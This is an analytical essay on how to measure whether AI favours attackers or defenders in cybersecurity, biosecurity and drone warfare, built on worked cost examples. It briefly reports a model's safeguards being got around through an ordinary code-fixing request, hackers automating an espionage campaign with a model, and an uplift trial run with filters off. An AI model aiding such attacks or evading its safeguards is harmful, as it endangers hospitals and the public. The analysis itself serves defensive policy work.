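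"AI lowers the cost of breaking into unpatched hospital networks" is easier to test, because it names a target and makes a claim about cost that could prove false. An analyst would still have to define the attacker, the mission and "unpatched". For example, the attacker might be a gang using a free model, the mission might be to lock patient records for a day with an even chance of success, and "unpatched" might mean that the hospital installs security fixes a month late. The choice of attacker matters a lot, because states can afford attacks that no gang would pay for. Computer Weekly reports that hostile states were behind three-quarters of recent attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals.

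The claim about hospitals also covers only the attacker's costs. Suppose the attack used to cost $20,000 and adequate protection against it cost $100,000, so the ratio of attack cost to protection cost was 0.2. With AI, the attack costs $5,000 and the protection costs $50,000, which lowers the ratio to 0.1. The balance has moved toward offense, even though the hospital saves $50,000 and the gang only $15,000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which applies Slayton's cost-based approach to AI, likewise treats the shift as depending on whose costs fall faster.

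*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers what would happen if AI made everything in cybersecurity much cheaper. Defenders spend more, so they might save more, but attackers could use their savings to attack more often. In the hospital example, if both original costs fell by 90 percent, the ratio would stay at 0.2 and the hospital would save $90,000. But a gang with $200,000 could attack 100 hospitals instead of 10. The ratio would not reflect that increase, so the analyst has to report the number of attacks separately.

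A measure also needs an assumption about how well each side uses AI. Under the optimality assumption, the hospital would run the best models available and install every fix promptly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organizations that depend on old software and patch slowly. An analyst who wants to know what AI makes possible should assume that both sides use it well. To forecast next year's break-ins, it makes more sense to assume that hospitals will keep patching as they do now.

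A model's offensive capability is hard to isolate. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capability belongs to the model, its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again) and the test procedure together. If a model breaks into 10 percent of test networks by itself and 60 percent with a good scaffold, the analyst has to include the cost of the scaffold and of all the retries.

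Test scores for attack and defense can't simply be subtracted from each other, because a ten-point gain on a hacking test doesn't cancel out a ten-point gain on a repair test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model might get slightly better at finding flaws while another gets better at writing fixes, and that the result depends on how the two kinds of performance interact. Converting both scores into the cost of one mission puts them on the same scale, though most of the effort goes into the conversion.

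### Forecasts of which side AI will help

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI may end up helping attackers more than defenders, although it doesn't consider this inevitable. CNAS accepts that AI has mostly helped defenders so far, by letting them monitor more systems and respond faster, but argues that this may change because the best models are getting expensive to run, AI may automate entire attacks, and attackers can tolerate unreliable tools more easily than defenders can.

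The argument about running costs is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs and devices, and a leading model needs $1,000 of computing to search each one thoroughly. Checking everything costs the company $1 million, while an attacker who picks 20 promising targets spends $20,000. But if they are all commercial products with 10,000 customers each, their makers can search them once for everyone, which reduces the company's share of the cost to $100. The argument is therefore stronger for the parts of a network unique to one company, such as its settings and passwords, than for the software it buys.

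The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) forecasts near-term gains for attackers, because AI can easily speed up finding flaws, writing attack code and deceiving people. Defenders' work of checking alarms, coordinating teams and maintaining software is harder to speed up. Later, defenders could gain a lasting advantage, because they can see their entire networks and have AI check them continuously. The National Academies also warn that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks, so these forecasts rest mostly on reasoning about workflows.

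Other researchers think that whether AI favors attackers or defenders depends on the target. An article in Lawfare predicts that automation will change the least at the high end, where state hackers go after large, rich organizations. Those organizations have more data about their own networks, and defensive AI usually improves with more data. If the prediction is right, AI could reduce cyber conflict between states, although the writer worries that frustrated attackers might risk one dramatic strike. This is compatible with the bleak view of slow-patching organizations in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, because AI could strengthen a large bank's defense while weakening a rural hospital's.

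According to CSET's own summary, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn's longer study identifies 44 ways AI could affect the balance and the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that the domain has too many aspects for a single answer. The effects can't be added up because nobody knows how large each one is.

Analysts have good reason to give up on measuring an offense-defense balance for AI as a whole, but not for specific uses of it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2023 article that AI resembles electricity, a general-purpose technology that changes almost everything a military does. Nobody has a useful answer to whether electricity favors offense, so a skeptic could conclude that the concept doesn't transfer to AI at all. But one can still ask narrower questions, such as whether electric searchlights increased attackers' losses at night.

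### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made it easier to find flaws in software. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the Internet, had received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

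AI can also carry out long attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called ranges, for testing hackers. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models solved the institute's hardest range, although its designers had not planted a flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 by urging organizations to connect fewer systems to the Internet and to install fixes within hours.

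Fixing software flaws quickly is hard. In Kenna Security's data, organizations took about 22 days to fix even half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products. After a fix is written, someone has to test it, because a bad fix can do as much damage as an attack. Installing the fix may also mean shutting down a machine that a hospital is using.

When a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, find what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 estimate that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks. In May 2025 the NCSC warned that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The table starts from the three-week figure, and its other numbers are invented.

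| | Days for attackers to build an attack | Days for the hospital to install the fix | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 21 | 30 | 9 |
| Only attackers use AI | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| Both use AI | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| The hospital patches faster still | 1 | 10 | 9 |

In the third row, the hospital installs fixes twice as fast with AI but is exposed for longer than before. It has to install them three times as fast to get back to nine days of exposure.

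The number of fixes matters too. If makers disclose 10 flaws a month in the hospital's software and each flaw leaves the hospital exposed for 9 days, an attacker can expect to find about 3 usable flaws at any time. If AI raises disclosures to 100 a month, the attacker can expect to find about 30. To get back to 3, the hospital would have to install every fix within about a day.

Defenders still have reason to look for flaws, because the flaws already exist and attackers with the same models could find them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, defenders gain from more searching once they have found nearly all the flaws. But they first have to get through a period when they know about far more flaws than they can fix, which fits the National Academies' forecast of near-term trouble.

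Data on real attacks are starting to show a rise in the use of AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September 2026 without a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Many of the attackers used ready-made frameworks that combine hacking tools with cheap models. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

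This is weaker evidence of a shift toward offense than it sounds, because the NCSC counted attacks that used AI, and that number would rise even if the same gangs carried out the same number of attacks with newer tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect. They may therefore make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks. None of the weaknesses were new, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The attacker's cost has probably fallen for badly maintained networks, but the NCSC's account gives little sign of a change for well-maintained ones.

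### An attack and a defense from the same research

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Unreleased versions of its Claude model had produced the results. One paper describes a new attack, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the other three strengthen confidence in a slower alternative.

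An analyst has to judge one attack and three defensive results by how they change the difficulty of a particular mission, not score them three to one for defense. One such mission is reading a message protected by ML-KEM, a US standard that uses lattices with a regular algebraic structure. So far the results haven't changed how hard that is. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, finds that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. The number of quantum operations the new attack requires has at least 302 digits.

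The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows more slowly with key size than it does for older attacks. Suppose, with invented formulas, that the best old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). For a key of size 512, the old attack takes about 2^154 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new one is useless. For a key of size 16,384, the old attack takes about 2^4,915 steps and the new one 2^2,744. Neither is feasible, but the larger key now adds much less security than its designers expected. Anthropic's attack scales in a similar way, so extra security requires a larger increase in key size, but today's messages are no easier to read. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but nobody knows whether they will make it practical.

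Defenders also have alternatives. The three supportive papers concern lattices without the regular structure, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. If governments had to switch to these lattices, defense would mean slower connections and years of replacing software. The US standards agency has also chosen a backup called HQC, which uses different mathematics.

Who learns of a result first can matter as much as the result itself. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. It had taken a similar approach in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use. Because the attack on HAWK was published before the scheme was adopted,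 it helps defenders avoid a weak scheme. The same mathematics would have helped offense if a hostile government had discovered the attack after banks adopted HAWK and kept it secret.

### Half a ratio in biology

The best experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work is a randomized trial of uplift, the improvement in performance from using an AI system. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. Half of the participants had only the Internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

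Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

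Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

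This covers only the attacker's half of a cost ratio. If an attempt costs the same with or without AI, a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate lowers the average cost per success by about 29 percent. To know which way the balance has moved, an analyst also needs to know what AI does for the people trying to detect and stop an outbreak.

Suppose cases double every five days and health officials used to notice an outbreak after 30 days. If AI lets them notice it after 20, the outbreak is a quarter as large when they start to respond. Even if attackers are 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of cases at that point falls to 0.35 times its earlier level. If AI doesn't speed up detection, the expected number rises to 1.4 times its earlier level, but the trial's result is the same whether or not detection is faster.

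Researchers could run a similar trial for defense by giving health laboratories samples from a simulated outbreak and timing their work with and without AI. They would also need to estimate the cost of the whole response, since officials who detect an outbreak sooner still have to make vaccines and persuade people to take them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions one study suggesting that biology already favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage. That could be right, but researchers can't confirm it by testing attackers alone.

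The trial is a limited measure even of attackers. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, either of which might stop a real attacker before the first task. Its participants were also beginners, and trained biologists might get more out of the models because they can spot a wrong answer.

### AI-guided drones and targeting

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) called it an open question whether uses of AI such as drone swarms would help offense or defense. Drones have since changed the war in Ukraine, but most have had human pilots. AI guidance addresses one weakness of piloted drones, their reliance on a radio link. When jamming cuts the link, software on the drone tracks the target and flies the last stretch without the pilot.

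Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent would then cut the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800.

But those savings depend on why drones were missing. If the targets are soldiers hiding in cellars, whom operators can rarely find, guidance might raise the hit rate from 5 to only 6 percent, and each hit would still cost $10,000. If both sides have AI guidance, it should help the defender more in a ground assault, because the attackers are usually easier to find.

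The opposite may be true for strikes on fixed targets. A defender can't hide a power station, and jamming is one of the cheapest ways to protect it. If AI makes jamming useless, the defender has to buy guns or interceptors. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia and used them to hit bombers parked at air bases. Ukrainian officials said AI took over on some drones that lost their signal. The raid made aircraft more expensive to protect, but we can infer little from it about the cost of taking territory.

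AI targeting systems, which sort through images and other data to suggest what to hit, raise a similar difficulty. Emelia Probasco of CSET found in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps could use one to do work that had taken about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But both attackers and defenders would benefit from needing fewer staff. An army that can already find 1,000 targets a day but has only enough shells for 100 also gains little from finding more.

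The hit rates and staff numbers would help estimate a cost ratio for a land war, but they can't replace one, because the same software lowers the cost of both stopping an armored column and destroying the power station behind it.

### Giving defenders a head start

If AI helps both attackers and defenders, governments and companies could try to help defenders more. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or better access to AI tools for cybersecurity. A related idea is to fund research into technologies that mainly protect.

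Both proposals seem to require knowing which uses of AI are defensive. Diplomats in Geneva could not settle the same question about weapons in 1932. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that offensive and defensive capabilities overlap heavily. An AI system that tests a network for weaknesses can help its owner fix them or an intruder get in. In June 2026 the US government suspended two leading models under export controls, reportedly because someone had got around a model's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Riegler and colleagues' account makes clear that the request was ordinary defensive work.

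Early access partly avoids this problem, because it requires sorting people instead of uses. A company can give a model to hospitals and software makers without deciding whether finding flaws is offensive. The sorting won't be perfect, though. The NCSC says that the hacking frameworks behind the recent attacks were originally designed for red teams, the specialists that organizations hire to test their security.

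Whether a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can use it. Suppose software makers get a model 90 days before attackers do, find a flaw by day 10 and publish a fix on day 40. A bank that installs fixes within 30 days is safe by day 70, 20 days before attackers get the model. A hospital that takes 180 days isn't safe until day 220. Early access may even leave the hospital worse off, because attackers can start studying the published fix on day 40 with whatever tools they already have, 50 days before they could have used the new model to look for the flaw themselves.

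To evaluate such a program, one would count how many computers had the fixes installed by the day attackers got a comparable model. Counting the flaws defenders found would make the program look much better than it was. The evaluator would also have to find out when attackers got comparable abilities. The National Academies expect restrictions on access to delay attackers only temporarily, partly because developers in many countries release models that anyone can download.

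Funding defensive technology is easier to justify when the technology is of little use to an attacker. Lohn recommends live patching, which installs fixes without shutting a system down, and software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure. Slowing down suspicious connections and requiring human approval to delete important files also help defenders much more than attackers. In biology, better ventilation would slow the spread of infection without helping anyone make a virus. A funder can support all of these without settling whether AI as a whole favors offense.

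Tools that find software flaws are a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites them as an example of defensive AI that may also speed up offense. Their effect depends on how quickly people install the fixes, so a funder might do more good by paying for installation.

### Defensive AI against hostile AI

A more ambitious claim is that AI deployed for defense can offset hostile AI. There are good reasons to think it will help. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how defenders could use AI to harden their systems and detect threats sooner. But even a large benefit to defenders might not offset what attackers gain from AI.

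An experiment could distinguish the two. Researchers would give two teams fixed budgets and run the same mission on the same simulated network four times, with AI on neither side, on each side alone, and on both sides. The figures in this table are invented.

| Attacker's chance of success | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers without AI** | 20% | 10% |
| **Attackers with AI** | 60% | 25% |

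Defensive AI here cuts the success rate of AI-assisted attacks from 60 to 25 percent, but attackers succeeded 20 percent of the time before anyone had AI, so defensive AI has not quite offset hostile AI. A company that tested its product only against AI-assisted attacks would report the fall from 60 to 25 percent, but could not tell its customers whether they were safer than before anyone had AI.

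The researchers would also have to measure the disruption the defense causes. A system that disconnects any computer it finds suspicious might stop nearly every attack but also disconnect a hospital's scanners twice a week. Dave Chismon, the NCSC official whose September warning Martin reported, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. An attacker can usually try again if its AI makes a mistake, but a mistake by a defender's AI may shut down the business.

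Defense in depth is a good example of what such an experiment should look for. It puts several barriers in an intruder's way, so that getting past one isn't enough. If there are five barriers and an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each, the chance of getting past all five is about 3 percent. An AI attacker that never gets tired might try each barrier three times. That raises its chance at each to 87.5 percent, and its chance of getting past all five to 51 percent.

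Detection can restore much of the protection. If each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack, the chance of getting past all five barriers drops to about 12 percent. The noisiness of today's hacking frameworks can therefore help defenders a great deal, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. An experiment that didn't let defenders watch and respond would miss this effect.

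Experts' expectations about layered defenses have been changing. In May 2025, Lohn called them promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, after Anthropic had disclosed that hackers used its model to automate much of an espionage campaign, Lohn argued that such attackers threaten the layered approach (CSET, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, 2025).

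### When the models change faster than the measurements

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models far surpass. The trial remains good evidence about those models and users, but a reader in December 2026 can't treat 1.4 as the current uplift.

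Cyber assessments have become outdated even faster. In September 2025 CNAS judged that AI systems had only nascent abilities to carry out complex, multistep operations by themselves. Fifteen months later two models had solved AISI's hardest range. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records Horne's 2026 prediction that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. By November 2026 the NCSC was already describing AI frameworks that exploited familiar weaknesses in many sectors.

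Comparing each new model with the previous ones can hide a large cumulative change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, rates cyber risk as limited if the model causes no material shift in the offense-defense balance and doesn't expand the threat compared with similar models that anyone can download. That is a sensible way to judge what one more release adds. But if ten models in a row each made an attack 5 percent cheaper than the last one did, together they would cut its cost by about 40 percent, even though no single release would look important.

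Researchers could keep a copy of a typical 2025 hospital network as a fixed reference point and test every new model against both that copy and a network with current software and defenses. If attackers' success rate rose from 20 to 70 percent on the old network but only from 20 to 30 percent on the current one, defenders would have offset most of the improvement in attack. If it rose to 70 percent on both, they would have offset none of it.

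The researchers would have to repeat the tests often and date every result. They would also have to choose a realistic current network. A network with every fix installed would show what defenders could achieve, but most hospitals' networks would be closer to the old one.
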